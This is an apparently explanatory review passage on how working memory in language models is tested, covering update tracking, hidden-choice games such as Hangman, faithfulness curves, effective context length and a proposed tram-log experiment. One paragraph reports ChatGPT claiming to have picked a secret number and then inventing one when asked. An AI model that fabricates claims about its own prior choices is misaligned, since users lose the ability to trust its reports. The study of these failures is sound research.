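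Telling the model to forget all earlier updates to a category improved accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and the errors began to cluster around the values just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange into the prompt, in which a user asked for the current values and an assistant answered, helped more. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash handled 150 updates about as well as it had handled 30 to 45 without it. The method works by making the model disregard everything earlier, which would be harmful if the user also needed the history.

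The prompt let models write notes before their final answers, but in three of four pairs, the reasoning version did no better than its non-reasoning counterpart. A reasoning chain could solve the task by updating a list of current values after each line, but with 46 categories and 100 updates each, that would take 4,600 revisions. The reasoning models often ran out of output space at about 100 updates or earlier. If a model looks up the latest values only at the end, every look-up is subject to the same interference as before. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones with larger reasoning budgets may do better.

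### Holding an unspoken choice

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, object to n-back tests because the letters remain in the prompt. In their view, a proper test should depend on something the model has never written down. They devised three such tests and ran them on up to 17 models.

In the first test, the prompt told the model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and included a ready-made reply in which the assistant claimed to have chosen one. For each of the ten numbers, the researchers then asked the model 200 times, in separate runs, whether that was its number. If the model had chosen a number, the shares of "yes" answers across all ten should add up to 1. For seven of the 17 models the total was 0, because they always answered "no".

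However, a total near 1 is not evidence that the model chose a number. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 when the range was 1 to 10, but 2.18 for 1 to 3 and 0 for 1 to 30. Unlike a person taking the test, a transformer computes its internal state from the text, so the same scripted conversation produces the same state on every run, apart from small numerical differences. Any hidden number would therefore also be the same every time. A model that always answered "yes" to 7 and "no" to everything else would score exactly 1, whether or not it had chosen a number before the question.

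In the second test, the model had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 trials. But when the researchers named the object in every question, so that there was nothing to remember, it still contradicted itself in 158 (79%). Most of these failures are therefore weak evidence about memory. With 250 questions, a contradiction rate of only about 0.6% per question would be enough to make 79% of trials fail.

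The third test was a number trick. The model had to think of four numbers, then copy, move and remove some of them over several turns until two remained, which should always be equal. Without a reasoning chain, no model succeeded more than 26% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time and o3-mini 97% of the time. These two could succeed without holding the numbers from the beginning, because all the instructions were still in the prompt and they could choose four numbers at the end and work through the steps in writing. The tests show that these models do not reliably keep an unwritten choice, but the title's broader conclusion also depends on a definition of working memory that excludes written notes.

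In Hangman, the host has to choose a secret word and answer guesses about its letters. Many chat systems discard the reasoning chain after each turn, so a word chosen in the chain is lost. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested directly whether keeping notes solves this problem. They argue that a model that sees only the public conversation cannot play properly. Two words may both fit the answers so far but require different replies to the next guess. The model sees the same conversation whichever word is secret, so it has no basis for giving different replies. This argument assumes that the model chooses the word freely. A model could also stay consistent by always deriving the same word from the same opening.

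Models were inconsistent. After four turns, the researchers asked the model for its secret word. In separate copies of the conversation, they asked whether the secret word was each of five words that fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. Each score comes from 50 games.

| Model | Public conversation only | Earlier reasoning chains kept | Short private notes |
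|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

The notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full chains took. Keeping text was not always enough. When Qwen3-32B had to play a patient with a secret illness, it scored 16% with its chains and 18% with notes, partly because it tended to reveal the illness.

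Without notes, a model can make things up about the conversation itself. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) describes five games in which ChatGPT claimed to have picked a secret number. When asked for the number at the end, it invented one in four games and said in the fifth that it had forgotten.

This problem does not arise when a model summarises a document in a single response, because the source and the reasoning chain stay in context until the answer is complete. It could arise in a longer conversation if the system discards the chain and the user then asks why the summary left something out. The model can reread the source and its summary, but not any reason it gave only in the chain.

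## What faithfulness curves say about working memory

Tests of working memory vary the number of items a model has to keep track of. Studies of faithfulness usually vary the length of the source instead and plot a score at each length. When the resulting curve slopes down, it is tempting to read it as a measurement of working memory:

1. Faithfulness falls as the input grows.
2. A fall shows that the model did not hold some of the information in the source.
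3. The curve therefore measures the model's working memory.

The first premise is true only of some models and tasks. Summaries of sources up to about 10,000 tokens often stayed equally faithful or became more faithful as the sources got longer. When models answered questions about longer documents, Roig found that fabrication usually rose with length, while Eliav found no fabrication at any length. The premise is best supported for accuracy on very long inputs, since all 11 models that Roig tested at 200,000 tokens were less accurate at that length than at 32,000.

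The second premise is weaker, because the source stays in the context word for word and a model can still fail to find or use it. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes MMMT-IF, a test in which a model answers questions about images over 20 turns while up to six formatting requirements accumulate. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. This made the input longer without changing the number of requirements, so much of the original failure must have come from the model not finding them.

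Even if a model loses information, the conclusion follows only if a longer input means a heavier load. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025), a paper on teams of language models, rejects this assumption.

### Rival explanations

Several other factors can change with input length, and each can change the shape of a faithfulness curve on its own. The table gives one earlier finding for each.

| Rival explanation | Evidence that it matters |
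|---|---|
| Longer output | GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score averaged 0.75 for short summaries and 0.69 for long summaries of the same sources |
| Metric error | AlignScore's average for the same summaries of court judgments rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when the checker saw more neighbouring sentences |
| Position | GPT-4o's faithfulness on the SummHay documents rose by 21.9 points when the key documents moved from the start to the end |
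| Distraction | Moving a maths problem to the middle of a 64,000-token prompt cost MiMo-v2-Flash 88 points among worked solutions and nothing among unrelated prose |
| Unfamiliar lengths | Llama 3.1 8B lost 50 points on a sum when masked filler increased only the distance between the evidence and the question |
| Changed willingness to abstain | Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 70% of Eliav's false-premise questions at 64,000 tokens and none at 2,000, though it recalled stated facts almost perfectly at both lengths |

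Willingness to abstain is especially hard to account for because it can rise or fall as the text grows. Eliav's models generally refused more with longer text, but two medical benchmarks showed the opposite. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) includes questions about facts that a patient's records do not state. Four models abstained on 88% to 99% of these questions when given only the most recent visit, and on 70% to 91% when given the full record. They abstained least when given no record, and one Claude model never abstained in that condition. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026), four models handled 14.8% of unanswerable questions correctly when they had the full patient history, compared with 33.5% when a search step selected passages related to the question.

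A full record differs from a single visit in content as well as length, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of length. They do show that a measure of unsupported answers can get worse with more text in one test and better in another because the model has become more or less likely to answer.

### What success and failure show

To answer correctly, a model usually has to find the relevant text, hold what it needs, combine it correctly and decide to answer. If lucky guesses are rare, it cannot succeed more often than it completes any one of these steps:

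$$P(\text{correct}) \le P(\text{holds what it needs}).$$

A correct answer is better evidence about working memory than a wrong one. At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 81.71% of Roig's single-document questions correctly, so it must have held what it needed at least that often. It scored 60.70% on questions that combine documents, but it could have held enough for anywhere from 60.70% to 100% of them, because its errors could come from a memory limit, missed documents or faulty arithmetic.

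Success also shows only that the model had enough capacity for that task under those conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question about a prompt with 7,000 facts, but it needed only one fact at a time, so the result does not show that it could reason about all 7,000 together.

Some failures disappear even when the load and length don't change. *Needle Threading* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2024) tested models on prompts filled with pairs of random codes. The second code in one pair could be the first code in another, and the model had to follow such a chain to its end. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on chains that ran forward through the text, with each link later than the last, than on chains that ran backward. Both directions have the same number of links, so a model that succeeds in only one direction does not simply lack room for them.

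In Wang and Sun's test with repeated updates, the order of the updates changed the shape of the accuracy curve. Accuracy declined gradually when updates to different categories came in random order. When the updates came in strict sequence, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of updates and then dropped almost to zero. A sudden drop is not a reliable sign that a model has reached a fixed capacity, since the same model's accuracy can decline gradually on the same kind of material.

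Even the temperature setting can affect a faithfulness score. In Roig's study, when Llama 3.1 8B was given 128,000 tokens of documents, 14% of its responses at temperature 0 ran on until they hit the output limit, compared with 2% at temperature 1. Counting these responses as errors would lower the score for a reason that has little to do with how much the model can hold in working memory.

### Effective context length depends on the definition

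Effective context length is how long an input can be before performance drops too far, so it depends on how large a drop is acceptable. In Roig's study, GLM 4.6's overall accuracy was 93.26% at 32,000 tokens, 85.81% at 128,000 and 37.65% at 200,000. The last column below assumes that accuracy changes linearly between those lengths.

| Required accuracy | Longest tested length that meets it | Estimated length |
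|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | None |
| 90% | 32,000 tokens | 74,000 tokens |
| 80% | 128,000 tokens | 137,000 tokens |
| 50% | 128,000 tokens | 182,000 tokens |

Lowering the accuracy threshold from 90% to 80% quadruples the effective context length by one method and nearly doubles it by the other. The estimates are also uncertain where accuracy falls sharply, because nobody tested the model between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens.

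The task matters just as much. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B scored about 93% on both single-document questions and questions that combine documents. At 200,000 tokens, it would still meet a 75% threshold on single-document questions, but not on those that combine documents.

Roberts and colleagues account for this by defining a separate effective length for each task. They measured accuracy at many combinations of input length and difficulty, interpolated between them, and drew a contour where accuracy crosses 75%. The table gives some of their results in thousands of characters, which they use because token counts differ between models.

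| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum input | 214 | 309 | 2,472 |
| Look up one code | 214 | 169 | 315 |
| Look up ten codes | 214 | 309 | 430 |
| Find ten codes that contain a certain symbol | 14 | 121 | 220 |
| Follow a chain of five links | 7 | 4 | 0 |

GPT-4o could use its whole window for lookups but only about 3% of the window to follow a chain. Claude and Gemini appear to handle ten codes at greater lengths than one, but this is an artefact of how the usable length is defined. For a single code, Roberts and colleagues use the length the model can manage at its worst position, but they don't apply this rule to ten codes.

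Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, propose a definition with no threshold. They call it the effective working set:

$$W_{\text{eff}} = \int_0^C \beta(L)\,dL,$$

where $C$ is the size of the context window and $\beta(L)$ is the probability that the model effectively uses information at position $L$. Suppose that one model with a 200,000-token window uses information at every position half the time, while another always uses the first half of the window and never the second. Both have an effective working set of 100,000 tokens. By a 75% bar, the first model is unreliable everywhere and the second is perfect for anything in the first half.

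Despite its name, this quantity does not measure how much a model can use at once. A model that could look up any fact perfectly, but only one at a time, would have $\beta(L) = 1$ everywhere and a working set as large as its context window. Lin and colleagues present the formula as a conceptual heuristic and report no new experiments. The evidence they cite suggests $\beta$ falls faster for reasoning than for simple retrieval, so the working set would also need a separate value for each task.

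Any of these measures can also mislead if the questions change with the length. In Roig's earlier study, Qwen3 Next 80B would exceed a 10% limit on fabrication at 32,000 tokens but meet it at 128,000, probably because the shorter test had so few questions. Eliav guarded against this by repeating 20 questions from the shortest text at every length. With bullet points, Gemini's score on the main questions rose from 90% at 256,000 tokens to 100% at 512,000, but its score on the repeated questions was near perfect at both lengths.

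### Experiments that partly separate load from length

Two of Wang and Sun's experiments, read together, come close to separating the effect of load, the number of categories the model had to report, from that of input length. In one, the prompt had a fixed length and always included all 46 categories. In the other, it contained only the categories to be reported. With two categories to report and 125 updates to each, the model read 5,750 updates in the first experiment and 250 in the second. Yet accuracy declined in nearly the same way in both as the load rose. In this task, load seems to have mattered far more than input length, though the answers also got longer as the load increased.

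Roberts and colleagues found the opposite. Asking for up to 25 codes instead of one made little difference to the stronger models, while longer inputs lowered accuracy substantially. This is probably because a model can write down one code before looking up the next, and no code has an outdated value that the model could confuse with the right one. Asking for more items does not necessarily increase how much a model must keep track of at once.

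Adding instructions also raises the load without adding much text. Eliav gave models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, such as words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all of them in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules and in none with 80. If every rule were equally easy and errors were independent, the score with 10 rules would imply about 60% with 80, so accumulated errors do not explain the drop. Scores also fell to about zero at 80 rules when Eliav counted only five rules that were always present. But one of those five set the number of words, which is harder to obey when a short essay must include dozens of required words. The scores may therefore have fallen because the rules conflicted, not because the models reached a memory limit.

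Kutomanov avoids such conflicts with rules that replace one word with another in a meaningless text. A program checks every replacement, and a statistical model separates the effects of the number of rules, the length of the text, the position of each word and the share of words to be replaced. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. The method expresses capacity as a number of rules, with an estimate of its uncertainty, but that number depends on the 95% threshold and on how often the rules apply. Because the rules stay in the prompt, it measures how many rules a model can apply reliably, which is broader than how many it can hold in working memory.

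### A test that crosses load with length

To draw conclusions about working memory from a faithfulness curve, a researcher would need to vary load and length independently. Suppose the source is a log of about 2,000 tokens, with two entries for each of 50 trams. A long version spreads the same entries evenly through 100,000 tokens of unrelated prose. With each version, the researcher asks whether more than half of a group of trams ended the day in the depot, using a group of either 5 trams or all 50.

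The model must reply "yes", "no" or "the log does not settle it", which fixes the output length and keeps the chance of a lucky guess about equal in every condition. A program can mark these replies, so no judge has to read the longer log. Some logs should omit a decisive entry to test whether the model abstains when it should. The model may write notes first in half of the runs, with enough room for every tram, and must answer immediately in the rest.

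| Explanation | 5 trams, 2,000 tokens | 50 trams, 2,000 tokens | 5 trams, 100,000 tokens | 50 trams, 100,000 tokens | Effect of notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory limit | Accurate | Inaccurate | Accurate | Inaccurate | Large gain with 50 trams at either length |
| Length effect | Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Gain only if notes help the model find entries |
| Answering habit that changes with length | Few abstentions | Few abstentions | Many abstentions | Many abstentions | Little change, unless writing notes alters the habit |

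An answering habit could also shift the other way, as in the medical benchmarks, so that the model abstains less often on the long log. In either case, the change should appear on both answerable and unanswerable questions. A memory limit or a length effect could produce wrong answers without this shift.

A drop with 50 trams would not be enough to establish a memory limit. Suppose that any mistake spoils the answer, and that the model misreads a tram's latest position 0.1% of the time in the short log and 1% in the long one. With independent errors, accuracy would be:

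| Number of trams | Short log | Long log |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 95.1% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 60.5% |

The error rate per tram does not depend on the number of trams here, even though load and length seem to make each other worse. The researcher should therefore also ask about single trams in each log, and calculate how often the combined answer would be right if those errors were independent. A score well below that prediction would be evidence for a memory limit.

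The model might also be bad at counting. To check, the researcher could supply a finished list of the trams' final positions and ask the same question. If the model still fails with 50 trams, the difficulty is in combining the positions, not in tracking them through the log.

### What a reasoning chain might be doing

If notes do improve the answers, the model may be using them to store results it would otherwise have to work out again, to copy passages from the source so that they are closer to the answer, or to write a draft and correct it. Only the first use is direct evidence that the model had trouble carrying intermediate results without writing them down.

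The chess questions in *HalluWorld* show how easily better analysis can be mistaken for better storage. Liu and colleagues gave models a long list of moves and asked about captures without showing the board. Thinking cut GPT-5.5's error rate on these questions from 85.4% to zero. It also cut errors from 47.3% to zero on questions about a board the model could see, such as whether a piece was defended. Those questions require analysis but no memory of earlier moves, so better analysis may explain part of the gain on the hidden board too.

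With thinking, GPT-5.4-mini's error rate fell from 49.3% to 7.3% on the visible board, but only from 83.3% to 75.0% on the hidden board. Being able to write notes evidently did not ensure that it tracked the game correctly. The study limited models without thinking to short answers, which may exaggerate these gains.

We can test each explanation with a different experiment. If the chain stores intermediate results, replacing it with only those results should preserve most of the gain, and changing one result should change the answer to match. For the tram log, these results would be a list of each tram's latest position.

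If a reasoning chain helps because the model rereads the relevant passages, placing those passages at the end of the prompt should help about as much without a chain. Repeating the requirements in MMMT-IF had a similar effect. But copying a passage also stores it, so the clearest evidence for storage would come from results that aren't in the source, such as a running total.

If the model is checking a draft, the first complete answer in its chain should be less faithful than the final one. A researcher could stop the chain at that first answer and compare the two. If they are equally faithful, any improvement in faithfulness came before the model began to check.
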